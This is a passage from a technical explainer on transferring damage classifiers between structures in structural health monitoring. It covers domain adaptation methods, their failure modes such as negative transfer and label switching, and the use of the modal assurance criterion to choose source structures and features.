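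The two bridges show why. Suppose half of the source's training readings are healthy, with a mean of 4.00 Hz, and half are damaged, with a mean of 3.80 Hz. The overall source mean is 3.90 Hz. A method that matches means will map the target's healthy mean of 5.00 Hz to 3.90 Hz instead of 4.00 Hz. That is the alarm threshold, so about half of all healthy readings will set off the alarm. If the method also matches the spread, it will stretch the target's healthy readings to cover both source groups. In both cases, the wrong mapping matches the source's overall statistics more closely than the correct one does.

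Poole and colleagues saw this failure in 2022 when they reduced the target data in their three-storey simulation to the healthy readings and ten readings from one type of damage. Standardising each building using all its data spread the target's two conditions across the source's four and made the classifier perform worse than it did without adaptation. NCA, which used only the healthy readings, still matched the right conditions.

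Pseudo-labels do not solve the problem. If the classifier labels every target reading as healthy, the damage classes have no target data to match, and minimizing the overall MMD still moves healthy readings towards the source's mix of healthy and damaged readings. If it labels readings from some warm days as damaged, because warmth lowers the frequency, minimizing the class MMDs moves those readings towards the source's damaged readings.

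Wang and colleagues measured the effect on adversarial training using images of handwritten digits, which were plain in the source and printed over patches of colour photographs in the target. They removed some digits from the target's training data but tested on all ten.

| Digits in the target's training data | No adaptation | DANN | One-sided DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 57% | 55% | 74% |
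| 3 | 57% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 57% | 77% | 77% |

A target set containing only one digit is like a structure with only healthy data, and on that set the DANN scored less than half as well as a network with no adaptation. The one-sided version first trains a network on the source alone, then penalises any change in the source features from the features that network produced. This mostly prevents the drop in performance, though placing digits over photographs is a much simpler change than moving to a different bridge.

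*Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) proves that when the target has only healthy data, the best solution of adversarial training makes the healthy features of the two structures coincide and keeps the source's damage features separate from them. The discriminator can still beat chance at this solution, because only the source has damage. If each batch has equal numbers of readings from the two structures and half the source readings are damaged, the discriminator can be right 75% of the time by assigning every damaged reading to the source and every healthy one to the target. Ordinary adversarial training aims for 50%, but 50% here would mean that the source's damage features had merged with the healthy ones. The classification loss prevents this. Without it, both the adversarial and MMD terms reach their minimum when the source's damage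 features coincide with the target's healthy features.

An engineer can therefore monitor the discriminator's accuracy during training and treat a fall to 50% as a warning. Accuracy near 75% is only weak reassurance. The training data include no damaged readings from the target, so no part of the loss controls where its damage will appear among the features. A more flexible network can match the healthy data in more ways, and the engineer cannot tell from those data which ways will lead to correct classification of damage.

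### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning reuses the weights of a trained network instead of aligning data. The engineer trains a network on the source structure, freezes its early layers, and retrains the later ones on labelled data from the target. This assumes that the early layers compute features that are useful on both structures, so the few target labels are needed only to adjust the later layers.

The examples of fine-tuning that Gardner and colleagues found in structural monitoring in 2021 all classified images. Engineers have since fine-tuned networks on vibration data too, but Poole and colleagues note that the applications they reviewed in 2025 needed labels from the target structure for every class of interest. Fine-tuning a damage classifier on only healthy labels can erase what it learned about damage on the source structure, because a network that classifies every reading as healthy fits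 those labels perfectly.

### Sharing a model across a population

A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each structure its own parameters, such as stiffness, and uses a second set of parameters to describe how these vary across the population. The review *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) recommends adding this second set for data from differing sources. *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions* (2023) calls the approach partial pooling, as opposed to modelling every structure separately (no pooling) or treating all data as if they came from one structure (complete pooling). Structures with long records help to estimate the parameters of those with short ones.

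In the simplest case, the estimate for one structure is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × structure's own mean + (1 − *w*) × population mean, with *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

where τ is the standard deviation between structures, σ the standard deviation of single readings from one structure and *n* the number of readings. Take a wind farm whose turbines have a mean first frequency of 0.300 Hz, with τ = 0.005 Hz and σ = 0.010 Hz. A new turbine's first four readings average 0.310 Hz. Then *w* is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.305 Hz. After 100 readings with the same average, *w* is 0.96 and the estimate is close to the turbine's own 0.310 Hz.

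*Anomaly Detection in Offshore Wind Turbine Structures using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2024) applies the idea to similar turbines in comparable soil. Each turbine has its own stiffness, drawn from a shared distribution. The model uses a polynomial to convert stiffness to natural frequency, which is faster than a computer simulation of the structure, and treats the remaining variation as measurement error.

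The approach needs healthy data from several structures and assumes that they belong to one population. If the new turbine stands on firmer ground than the others, the model will at first predict too low a natural frequency and may flag healthy readings as abnormal. These false alarms become rarer as the turbine's own record grows. A population model of healthy behaviour mainly improves novelty detection early in a structure's life. Recognising a type of damage seen elsewhere in the population also requires assuming that this damage affects every structure to a similar degree.

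### Starting from a finite-element model

A finite-element model divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates how they vibrate together. An engineer can weaken any piece and record the resulting frequencies, so the number of labelled damage examples is limited only by computing time. The source is then a simulation of the target itself, so differences in design matter less. *Cross domain structural damage identification* reduces the mismatch between model and structure. It first builds many finite-element models with varied parameters and uses a neural network to pick the one closest to the real structure. It then reduces the remaining gap with adversarial training.

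One correction may not fit every kind of damage. *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for machine bearings, the gap between simulation and measurement differs from one fault type to another. A single transformation that closes the gap for one fault misaligns the others. This applies to NCA too, because it uses the same shift and scale for every condition. For example, a model that matches a bridge's healthy frequencies exactly can still be wrong about a cracked bearing.

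In *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks*, Tomassini, García-Macías and Ubertini (2025) combined finite-element models with fine-tuning. Their source was the 340 m Volumni Bridge in Perugia, Italy, and their target was the 122.5 m Méndez-Núñez Bridge in Granada, Spain. Both are five-span prestressed concrete bridges. They built a finite-element model of each bridge and adjusted it to match the bridge's measured vibration. They divided each deck into 20 regions and treated damage as a loss of stiffness in one or more of them.

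The neural network predicts the natural frequencies and mode shapes from the stiffness of the 20 regions, much faster than the finite-element model does. Tomassini and colleagues trained it on 1,024 simulations of the Italian bridge, then froze the general layers and retrained the output layers on 256 simulations of the Spanish one. On 1,024 new simulations of the Spanish bridge, the network reproduced the finite-element results almost exactly for all eight modes they transferred. The method requires both bridges to have the same number of spans and the regions to be in the same relative positions. The network's inputs are ratios that cancel out differences in span length, mass and cross-section.

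To find damage, a Bayesian calculation uses the network to infer each region's stiffness from the measured vibration. It starts by assuming that every region is sound, tries thousands of stiffness combinations, and keeps those that best explain the measurements. The output is a range of likely stiffness for each region instead of a damage class. Processing each hourly reading takes about three and a half minutes on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for continuous monitoring.

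Tomassini and colleagues tested this on a week of readings from the Spanish bridge in October 2023, to which they added four cases of simulated damage. Two cases reduced the stiffness of two neighbouring regions by 15%, and two reduced it by 70% over a length of 2.5 or 3 m. When the calculation used only frequencies, it found the damaged regions but also placed damage in the matching regions on the other half of the bridge, because a symmetrical bridge has nearly the same frequencies whichever half is damaged. Adding mode shapes largely removed the false locations. A 15% loss in the middle of the central span was still harder to detect than the same loss on either side of a pier.

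The damage also stood out from daily temperature changes, which the team deliberately left in the data, but the data covered one week in October, with neither frost nor summer heat. Tomassini and colleagues capped the calculated loss at 20% in each region, so the calculation could not measure the full severity of a worse loss.

The transfer reduced the number of simulations needed but not the number of damage labels. The Spanish bridge still needed its own finite-element model, matched to its own vibration records, before the network could learn about it. Tomassini and colleagues give no result for a network trained only on the 256 Spanish simulations, so it is unclear how much the Italian bridge contributed.

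The simulated damage came from the same finite-element model that was used to train the network. The recorded frequencies were reduced by the amount the model predicted for each damage case. If the model misrepresents how cracks affect the bridge, the test would not reveal it, because the simulated damage and the detector would share the same error. Even for the undamaged bridge, the adjusted model was off by up to 1.75% on some frequencies, which is similar to the largest frequency change in three of the four damage cases (1.6% to 1.9%).

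## Why matching unlabelled data does not prove that transfer worked

After adapting a classifier, an engineer can plot the readings from both structures to see how well they overlap. Even when they overlap well, the classifier can mislabel every damaged reading on the target structure.

### Negative transfer

The risk of a classifier on the target is its average loss over target readings and their true labels. The loss can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, or a cost in euros. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, say that negative transfer occurs when

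*R*(*A*(*S*, *T*)) > *R*(*A*(∅, *T*))

where *R* is the risk, *A* the training algorithm, *S* the source data, *T* the target data and ∅ the absence of source data. They put the same algorithm on both sides so that any extra risk comes from the source data and not from a change of method.

Neither side can be computed without target labels, because the risk is an average over true labels. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) makes this point about the right-hand side. Labels from the healthy state alone give only the false-alarm part of the risk.

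The right-hand side is also easy to beat. An algorithm trained only on healthy target readings will label everything healthy, which is the same as doing nothing and loses €5,000 a year at the costs used earlier. A transferred detector that catches 10% of damage with a 0.001% daily false-alarm rate costs about €4,520 a year, so its transfer is not negative by the formal definition, even though the novelty detector costs little more than half as much.

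As inspectors add labels, a classifier trained only on target data improves, and adding data from even a slightly different source can start to make predictions worse. Poole and colleagues note that errors matter most near the end of a structure's life, when damage is more likely.

### One set of readings, three error rates

Recall the source bridge with 1,000 labelled readings, of which 10% fell below 3.8 Hz. Suppose a classifier reports damage below that frequency, and 20% of the readings from an unlabelled target bridge are low. At least three explanations fit:

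- **Covariate shift.** A given frequency means the same on both bridges, so 60% of low readings and 4.4% of the others come from damage.
- **Label shift.** Healthy readings are spread as they were on the source, and so are damaged ones, but damage is more common.
- **Warm weather.** The target is undamaged, and heat has lowered its frequency.

| Explanation | Share of readings damaged | Missed-detection rate | False-alarm rate | Overall error |
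|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 15.6% | 23% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Label shift | 28% | 40% | 4.4% | 14.4% |
| Warm weather | 0% | unknown | 20% | 20% |

Collecting more unlabelled readings would only make the estimate of the 20% more precise. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that, for an arbitrary classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine the target accuracy only if some assumption about the shift leaves only one possible distribution of labels given inputs on the target. So no method can estimate accuracy from these data alone under every kind of shift. Their own estimator did well on many image and language datasets, but they state that it must fail on some.

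Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, reach a similar conclusion for each class separately, even with unlimited unlabelled readings. They construct two targets that have identical readings but in which one class occupies different regions. A classifier that has to be reliable on both must return more than one label for the readings whose class differs between them. On a bridge, a reading labelled "healthy or damaged" would require another inspection.

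These proofs allow the target to differ from the source in any way, whereas two bridges that obey the same mechanics are more closely related than that. Han and colleagues accept that an assumption such as covariate shift or label shift can make guarantees possible without labels. But the engineer has to justify the assumption from knowledge of the structures, because the unlabelled readings are consistent with more than one.

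### The error bound and its unseen term

The best-known guarantee for domain adaptation comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a two-class classifier,

target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ

plus an allowance for limited samples, which shrinks as readings accumulate.

The source error comes from source labels. The divergence *d* measures how differently the readings are spread on the two structures. Any two classifiers of the type in use disagree on some share of the readings from each structure, and *d* is twice the largest gap between the two shares, over all pairs of classifiers. Calculating *d* requires no labels because it compares classifiers only with each other. In practice, engineers approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two structures' readings apart, much as the discriminator in an adversarial network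 does.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier of that type can achieve. Computing it requires target labels.

The proof shows why λ cannot be dropped. Call the transferred classifier *h* and the best joint classifier *h\**.

1. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. The target error of *h* is therefore at most the target error of *h\** plus their disagreement on the target.
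2. By the definition of *d*, their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½*d*.
3. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Their disagreement there is at most the source error of *h* plus the source error of *h\**.

Adding these up leaves the source error of *h*, ½*d*, and the two errors of *h\**, which sum to λ.

Adaptation methods work on the first two terms and assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the relevant case, and this is reasonable for their examples from language, since a noun is mostly still a noun in a different kind of document. With two bridges, though, the engineer is still trying to find out whether one classifier could work for both. Poole concludes that such bounds can't be applied directly in practice, because valid measures of the distributions are hard to obtain.

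Even with a known λ, the bound would be poorly suited to damage detection. It limits the overall error, so if 1% of readings come from damage, a bound of 2% still allows the classifier to miss all of them. It is also very loose when the target has only healthy readings. If half the source readings come from damage, a perfect damage classifier and one that always reports "healthy" disagree on 50% of source readings and on no target readings, so ½*d* is at least 0.5. The bound is then at least 50%, however good the transfer is.

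### How alignment can raise the error

λ depends on the features, so a method that changes the features can increase it. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single feature. In damage terms, source readings spread evenly from −1 to 0 and are damaged above −½. Target readings spread evenly from 1 to 2 and are damaged below 1½. The rule "damaged between −½ and 1½" makes no mistakes on either structure.

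Suppose we align the two sets of readings by adding 1 to every source reading and subtracting 1 from every target reading. Both sets then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they match perfectly. But the damaged half is the upper half on the source and the lower half on the target, so any label a classifier gives to a value is right on one structure and wrong on the other. Its error rates on the two structures therefore add up to 100%, and λ rises from 0 to 1. A classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target reading.

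Alignment also causes errors when damage is more common on one structure than on the other. Suppose half the source readings are damaged but only 1% of the target's are. A classifier with no source error calls half the source readings damaged. If the features match perfectly, it calls half the target readings damaged too, and at least 49% of all target readings get the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version:

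source error + target error ≥ ½(√*D*(labels) − √*D*(features))²

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. *D*(labels) compares the shares of healthy and damaged readings on the two structures, and *D*(features) compares the aligned features. The inequality applies when *D*(labels) is at least as large as *D*(features). With perfect alignment in this example, the right-hand side is about 0.14. This is a weaker bound than the 49% from direct counting, but it also covers imperfect alignment and holds however much data is available.

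Zhao and colleagues saw the effect when they trained adversarial networks to transfer between three sets of digit images with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the target peaked within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, but an engineer without target labels would have seen only the accuracy on the source, which kept rising.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the inequality to any number of classes and proposes a remedy. The method estimates the target's class proportions from how often the classifier predicts each class there, then weights the source classes to match before aligning. The 28% in the table above comes from the same kind of calculation. If each class has the same feature distribution on both structures, the source and target error rates add up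 to at most twice the source error rate of the worst class.

That is a strong guarantee, but it depends on a condition that involves target labels, so engineers can use unlabelled data to disprove the condition but not to confirm it. If the condition holds, the target's readings must look like the reweighted mixture of source classes, so a mismatch disproves it. The readings could still match if two classes had swapped, with each producing the readings that the other produced on the source structure.

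### Label switching

Suppose damage at midspan lowers the first natural frequency of the source bridge but the second frequency of the target, and damage at quarter-span does the reverse. This could happen if the source is a simple span, the target is an arch, and an engineer pairs their frequencies by order. The lowest mode of a simple span bends the deck most at the middle. In the lowest mode of many arches, one half rises as the other falls, and the middle barely bends.

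The table gives the average reading in each condition, as the number of healthy standard deviations from the healthy mean. To keep the example simple, each kind of damage lowers only one frequency.

| Condition | Source: first, second frequency | Target: first, second frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Damage at midspan | −6, 0 | 0, −6 |
| Damage at quarter-span | 0, −6 | −6, 0 |

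If each condition accounts for a third of the readings, both bridges have three groups of the same size in the same places, so their data overlap perfectly. The source classifier detects nearly all the damage on the target but gives the wrong location every time, whereas random guessing between the two locations would be right half the time.

The bound also holds for three classes, and in this example it equals the target error. Ignoring the slight overlap between groups, the source error and *d* are both zero. Any label for a damaged group is wrong on at least one bridge, so λ is two-thirds, which is also the fraction of target labels that are wrong. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example, in which the target differs from the source only in its labelling. In that case, no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can show which of two features the classifier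 should use.

None of the usual warning signs appears. The target readings fall in the middle of the source groups, so the classifier's confidence is high, and training on pseudo-labels only reinforces the swap.

Among 360 transfers between simulated structures, *Physics-informed transfer learning for SHM via feature selection* found several in which the readings matched closely but accuracy was low. It attributes the low accuracy to label switching, which symmetry between the structures may have caused in some cases.

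A wrong location can be worse than none, because an inspector sent to quarter-span finds nothing and records a false alarm while the crack at midspan keeps growing. A novelty alarm with no location would have prompted a check of the whole deck. *Quantifying the value of information transfer in population-based SHM* (2023) lists non-unique solutions among the causes of negative transfer, and swapping midspan and quarter-span damage is a clear example. One confirmed case of midspan damage would reveal the swap.

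### A crack that passes as healthy

Two structures can also differ in their sensitivity to damage without any visible mismatch. The two bridges used earlier to illustrate normal condition alignment (NCA) are an example. The healthy source bridge has a mean frequency of 4.00 Hz and a standard deviation of 0.04 Hz, while the healthy target bridge has a mean of 5.00 Hz and a standard deviation of 0.05 Hz. The classifier classifies frequencies below 3.90 Hz as damage.

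On the source, a certain crack lowers the frequency by three standard deviations, to 3.88 Hz on average. On the target, the same crack lowers it by only one, to 4.95 Hz, perhaps because the target's girders are deeper or because the crack sits where the mode bends the deck less. NCA maps 4.95 Hz to 3.96 Hz, so the classifier labels it healthy.

If individual readings scatter around these averages as healthy readings do, the classifier catches about 69% of cracked readings on the source and 7% on the target, with a false-alarm rate of 0.6% on both. Before the crack appears, the target's data are the same whether the detection rate is 69% or 7%. After it appears, the cracked readings fall well inside the healthy group, so the overlap looks better than it would if the detector were working.

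This failure is not necessarily negative transfer, because a novelty detector with its alarm set at the same 2.5 standard deviations would also catch 7%. The harm comes from quoting the source's detection rate for the target, which overstates the target's rate tenfold. Averaging many readings could reveal a lasting drop of 1%, but Hekič and colleagues measured shifts caused by temperature that were at least as large.

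### What healthy data can anchor

An engineer might reply that the target's healthy readings have reliable enough labels and determine the mapping. Poole argues that if NCA's assumption of a single shift and scale holds in every condition, the mapping learned from healthy readings also maps damaged readings correctly, including those from types of damage the target has never had.

A flexible method may map the target's healthy readings onto the source's damaged ones, but NCA cannot, because it aligns the two healthy groups. Lost stiffness lowers frequencies, so damaged readings should lie below healthy ones on both bridges once the engineer has removed the effects of weather. This would rule out the reversal in Zhao and colleagues' example, where damaged readings lie above the healthy ones on one structure and below them on the other. Healthy data, together with the known direction of the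 frequency shift, are a reasonable start for detecting that something has changed.

They are much less useful for location. In the label-switching example, the healthy groups coincide exactly, and the error is in which frequency responds to which damage. They also don't reveal sensitivity, since the cracked bridge had perfectly aligned healthy data too. *Physics-informed transfer learning for SHM via feature selection* states that NCA needs damage at a given place to change the frequencies by similar proportions on both structures. Healthy readings contain no damage, so they cannot confirm that this condition holds.

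Anchoring can fail even when the only aim is novelty detection. *Domain Adaptation for One-Class Classification* (2019) aligned operating data between gas turbines to train novelty detectors for units with short records. Across all pairs of turbines, alignment made a useful detector more likely, with fewer false alarms and more faults detected. For some turbines, though, certain alignment methods reduced the number of partner turbines that gave a working detector. The study did not establish how to pick a good partner in advance.

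Engineers borrow data from another structure mainly to learn what is damaged and where, but healthy data from the target structure cannot show whether that part of the transfer worked. Evidence that it did must come from the physics of the two structures or from inspected damage.

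## Choosing the source structure and the features

An engineer usually has to choose a source structure before the target has shown any damage. Design drawings show which parts and which kinds of damage the two structures share. Vibration data from the undamaged structures show which natural frequencies are likely to respond to damage in the same way on both.

### Similarity from design data

To compare two designs, the engineer breaks each structure into simple pieces, such as beams, plates and columns, and records how they join. *Towards risk-informed PBSHM* describes turning this record into an attributed graph, a network in which each node is a piece, with its dimensions and material attached, and each link is a joint. Software then finds the largest part that two graphs share. A common score for the match is the Jaccard index:

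size of shared part / (size of graph A + size of graph B − size of shared part)

A two-span bridge can be represented as a row of five pieces: abutment, deck, pier, deck, abutment. A three-span bridge is a row of seven. The longest row they share is abutment, deck, pier, deck, so their Jaccard index is 4/(5 + 7 − 4) = 0.5. Both bridges have end spans, but only the three-span bridge has a middle span, so a source label for middle-span damage doesn't apply to a two-span target.

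*Towards population-based structural health monitoring, Part IV* (Gardner, Bull and colleagues, 2020) sets out which features and labels two structures share when they differ in only one respect, such as topology (the way their parts connect).

| The structures differ in | Matching natural frequencies | Damage present | Location | Type | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
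| Material | yes | yes | yes | depends | depends |
| Topology | no | yes | no | depends | depends |

A carbon-fibre wing can delaminate (its layers separate) but a steel one cannot, so the label "delaminated" does not apply to steel. The types of joint damage also differ between a bolted structure and a welded one.

A "yes" in the table means only that the label exists on both structures, and its meaning may still differ between them. A 50 mm crack removes about 27% of the bending stiffness at that point of a rectangular beam 0.5 m deep, but only 14% if the beam is 1 m deep, because stiffness grows with the cube of the depth. A label for stiffness loss therefore transfers better than one for crack length. Liang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Feature Fusion and Structural Metadata Integration for Transferable Post-Earthquake Damage Classification*, dealt with the same problem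 in simulated concrete buildings. They defined damage by how far one floor moves relative to the next, and calculated a separate limit for each building because the same movement can be harmless in one frame and serious in another. Most studies of earthquake damage use a fixed limit.

Material and size can matter even when two graphs match. In *On the influence of structural attributes for transferring knowledge*, Delo, Brennan and colleagues (2024) transferred novelty detectors between three model aircraft with almost the same layout: a steel one with a 2 m wingspan, a half-size steel one and a half-size aluminium one. For the large steel aircraft, the small steel one was a slightly better source than the aluminium one. Detection on the small steel aircraft was good with either source. Transfer improved detection for every pair, but the baseline detector was trained on only five healthy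 readings. Delo and colleagues warn that chance may have affected results from such small samples.

Graph scores need no sensor data, so an engineer can compare possible sources before installing anything on the target. But drawings do not show a seized bearing or softened ground, and a graph score does not show which natural frequencies will respond to damage in the same way on both structures.

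### Mode shapes and sensitivity to damage

Two masses on springs show why damage in one place affects some modes more than others. The masses are equal and stand in a row between two walls, with three springs of stiffness *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ joining wall, mass, mass and wall. If a mode moves the masses by ψ₁ and ψ₂, its stiffness is

*k*₁ψ₁² + *k*₂(ψ₂ − ψ₁)² + *k*₃ψ₂²

Each term comes from one spring and grows with the square of how far the mode stretches it. A small percentage loss of stiffness in a spring lowers the frequency by half that percentage times the spring's share of the total.

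With equal springs, the masses move together in the first mode (1, 1) and in opposite directions in the second (1, −1). The three terms are in the ratio 1 : 0 : 1 for the first mode and 1 : 4 : 1 for the second.

| 10% stiffness loss in | First frequency | Second frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Left spring | −2.5% | −0.8% |
| Middle spring | 0% | −3.3% |

A much heavier pair of masses on much stiffer springs would have the same mode shapes and the same percentage changes in frequency. Normal condition alignment (NCA) could then align the damaged readings as well as the healthy ones, if the healthy scatter also matched in percentage terms. Damage to the right spring would change the two frequencies in the same way as damage to the left one, so a classifier using only these frequencies could not distinguish the two cases, whichever source structure was used.

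### The modal assurance criterion

To calculate the modal assurance criterion (MAC), an engineer needs sensors at matching positions on the source and target. They give each mode shape as a list of movements, ψₛ and ψₜ, and

MAC = (ψₛ · ψₜ)² / ((ψₛ · ψₛ)(ψₜ · ψₜ))

where the dot means multiplying the two lists sensor by sensor and adding the results. The score is 1 if one list is a multiple of the other and 0 if the products cancel out. Squaring removes the sign, since a mode that moves up and then down is the same mode as one that moves down and then up.

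Suppose the simple span and the arch from the label-switching example each have three sensors, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the span.

| Mode | Quarter | Half | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple span, first | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Simple span, second | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Arch, first | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Arch, second | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |

For the simple span's first mode and the arch's second, the dot product is 0.28 + 1 + 0.35 = 1.63, so the MAC is 1.63²/(1.98 × 1.41) = 0.95. Repeating this for every pair gives the MAC matrix:

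| | Arch, first | Arch, second |
|---|---|---|
| Simple span, first | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Simple span, second | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Pairing the frequencies by order gives an average modal assurance criterion (MAC) of 0.01, while pairing them by mode shape gives 0.97. An engineer who computed the MAC matrix would compare the simple span's first frequency with the arch's second and avoid the swapped locations.

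The MAC depends on where the sensors are. Three sensors at these positions cannot separate the simple span's first mode from its seventh, because the two shapes have the same values there, apart from the sign. In *Physics-informed transfer learning for SHM via feature selection* (2025), Poole and colleagues compared the mode shapes of two finite-element models of a beam using only the centre line, where a twisting mode hardly moves, and the MAC could not distinguish the twisting mode from a bending one.

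Two structures with a high MAC can also differ in how sensitive their frequencies are to damage, because the MAC compares how far points move, not how sharply the structure bends between them. In the pair with a MAC of 0.95, the quarter point moves 0.7 times as far as midspan on the simple span but only 0.4 times as far on the arch. Damage near midspan could therefore change the two frequencies by different percentages.

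### Testing the MAC on 20 simulated structures

Poole and colleagues tested how well the MAC predicts successful transfer. They simulated 20 structures, each a row of ten masses joined by springs, with one to three extra springs tying some of the middle masses to the ground. The positions of the extra springs varied between structures. The classifier used ten natural frequencies to distinguish ten classes, one healthy and nine with a crack at a different position. The researchers excluded pairs whose ground springs were identical or mirror images, leaving 360 transfers.

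For each transfer, they applied NCA and gave each target reading the label of the closest source reading. They compared the accuracy with four measures of similarity. Two of these, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the proxy-A distance, compare only the marginal distributions. The proxy-A distance is the usual approximation to the divergence *d* in the error bound. The joint MMD also compares each class, which requires the true target labels. The fourth is the average MAC over the paired modes.

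| Measure | Target data needed | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | Unlabelled readings | −0.14 |
| Proxy-A distance | Unlabelled readings | 0.04 |
| Average MAC | Healthy mode shapes | 0.82 |
| Joint MMD | Labelled readings from every class | −0.91 |

A smaller distance means greater similarity, so a good distance measure should have a correlation close to −1 with transfer performance. The MMD and proxy-A distance barely predicted which transfers would work, even with unlabelled target readings from every kind of damage. The MAC needed one set of mode shapes from each healthy structure and did almost as well as the joint MMD, which cannot be calculated for a real target.

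A correlation of 0.82 means that the average MAC accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy (0.82² = 0.67). The 360 transfers provide less evidence than 360 independent ones would, because they reuse the same 20 structures, each in up to 38 transfers. The structures were simulated and linear, so the mode shapes had none of the error that wind, traffic and imperfect sensors cause on a bridge.

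### Selecting features with the MAC

Two structures may share some modes but not others, so Poole and colleagues also used the MAC to decide which frequencies to keep. Their method pairs each source mode with the target mode that gives the highest MAC, then searches for the set of pairs that maximises

λ × average MAC − source classification loss

with a penalty for using the same mode twice. The loss term is there because a pair of modes can look identical and still be useless for recognising damage. The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims.

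The number of frequencies and λ are normally tuned on target labels. Poole and colleagues instead treated five of the structures as fully labelled, hid the labels of each in turn, and chose the settings that worked best for transfers among the five, which were λ = 0.1 and seven of the ten frequencies. An owner with several labelled structures could test a transfer in the same way.

They tested the settings on the remaining 342 transfers:

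| Method | Mean accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.10 |
| NCA, all ten frequencies | 0.45 |
| NCA, then transfer component analysis (TCA) | 0.45 |
| NCA, then balanced distribution adaptation | 0.45 |
| NCA, seven frequencies chosen with the MAC | 0.58 |
| The same, then balanced distribution adaptation | 0.61 |

Without adaptation, the classifier did no better than guessing among ten classes. More flexible alignment methods did not improve average accuracy beyond NCA, even though they had unlabelled readings from every damage class. Discarding three frequencies raised average accuracy by 13 points. Keeping too few frequencies also reduced accuracy, because the classifier had less information about damage.

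With a mean accuracy of 0.58, 42% of readings are mislabelled on average. The mean includes many poor pairs that an engineer could have rejected because of their low MAC, so careful selection could achieve a higher accuracy. The pooled accuracy also does not give the false-alarm rate in service, because nine-tenths of the test readings came from damaged structures.

### Two helicopter blades

In the same study, Poole and colleagues then moved from simulation to two full-size helicopter blades, a metal one from a Robinson R44 and a composite one from a Gazelle. The blades were nearly the same length (4.88 and 4.83 m), but the composite blade was 37% heavier. They chose the pair by engineering judgement, so the experiment tested the choice of features but not the choice of source.

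The researchers simulated damage by attaching masses to the blades instead of cutting them. They placed a small or a large mass, scaled to the blade's weight, at one of two positions along each blade, and shook both blades at the same time. This gave four damage classes of ten readings each, in addition to 25 healthy readings. The candidate features were strips of the frequency response around each of eight natural frequencies. The researchers used the modal assurance criterion (MAC) to select two strips, around the fourth and fifth modes.

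| Method | Metal to composite | Composite to metal |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| NCA, all eight modes | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| NCA, two modes chosen with the MAC | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| The same, then balanced distribution adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores without adaptation match those of a classifier that gives every reading the same label. Such a classifier is right for 10 of the 65 readings (0.15) if it always answers with the same damage class, and for 25 (0.38) if it always answers "healthy".

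Using more than two modes made the results worse. The first three modes were also similar on the two blades, but the masses hardly affected them. Poole and colleagues expect this difficulty to be common because low modes tend to be alike across structures but insensitive to damage, while the modes that help locate damage are often local and harder to match.

The samples were small, and an accuracy of 0.85 on 65 readings (55 correct) would have a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 91% even if the readings were independent. They were not, because the team took all ten readings of each damage state in one unbroken run. The last four healthy readings had drifted on both blades, perhaps because of temperature or handling, so a classifier could partly be recognising the run rather than the damage. The perfect scores in the last row also depended on unlabelled target readings from all four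 damage classes, which a newly monitored structure would not have.

Added masses are an imperfect substitute for cracks. A mass lowers a natural frequency most where the mode moves most, whereas a crack lowers it most where the mode bends or stretches most. Poole and colleagues point out that cracks also grow differently in metal and in composites. The blade results are therefore evidence that a classifier can transfer the location and size of an added mass between similar shapes, but not that it can transfer a crack label.

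### The expected value of a transfer

A similarity score does not tell an owner whether a transfer is worth attempting. *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM* (2023) proposed converting it into an expected value, which the owner could compare with the cost. Hughes, Delo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the value of positive transfer*, carried out the calculation on eight model aircraft. The steps are:

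1. Take two labelled structures, hide the labels of one, and transfer a classifier to it from the other.
2. Compare the predictions with the hidden labels, and record the shares that were correct, false alarms, missed damage and damage in the wrong place.
3. Repeat this for every pair, and fit curves that predict the four shares from the similarity of the two structures.
4. For a new target, use the curves to predict the four shares for each possible source, and multiply them by the value of each outcome.
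5. Subtract the value of the predictions that the owner would have without transfer.

The result is the expected value of information transfer. If it is negative, the owner should expect negative transfer.

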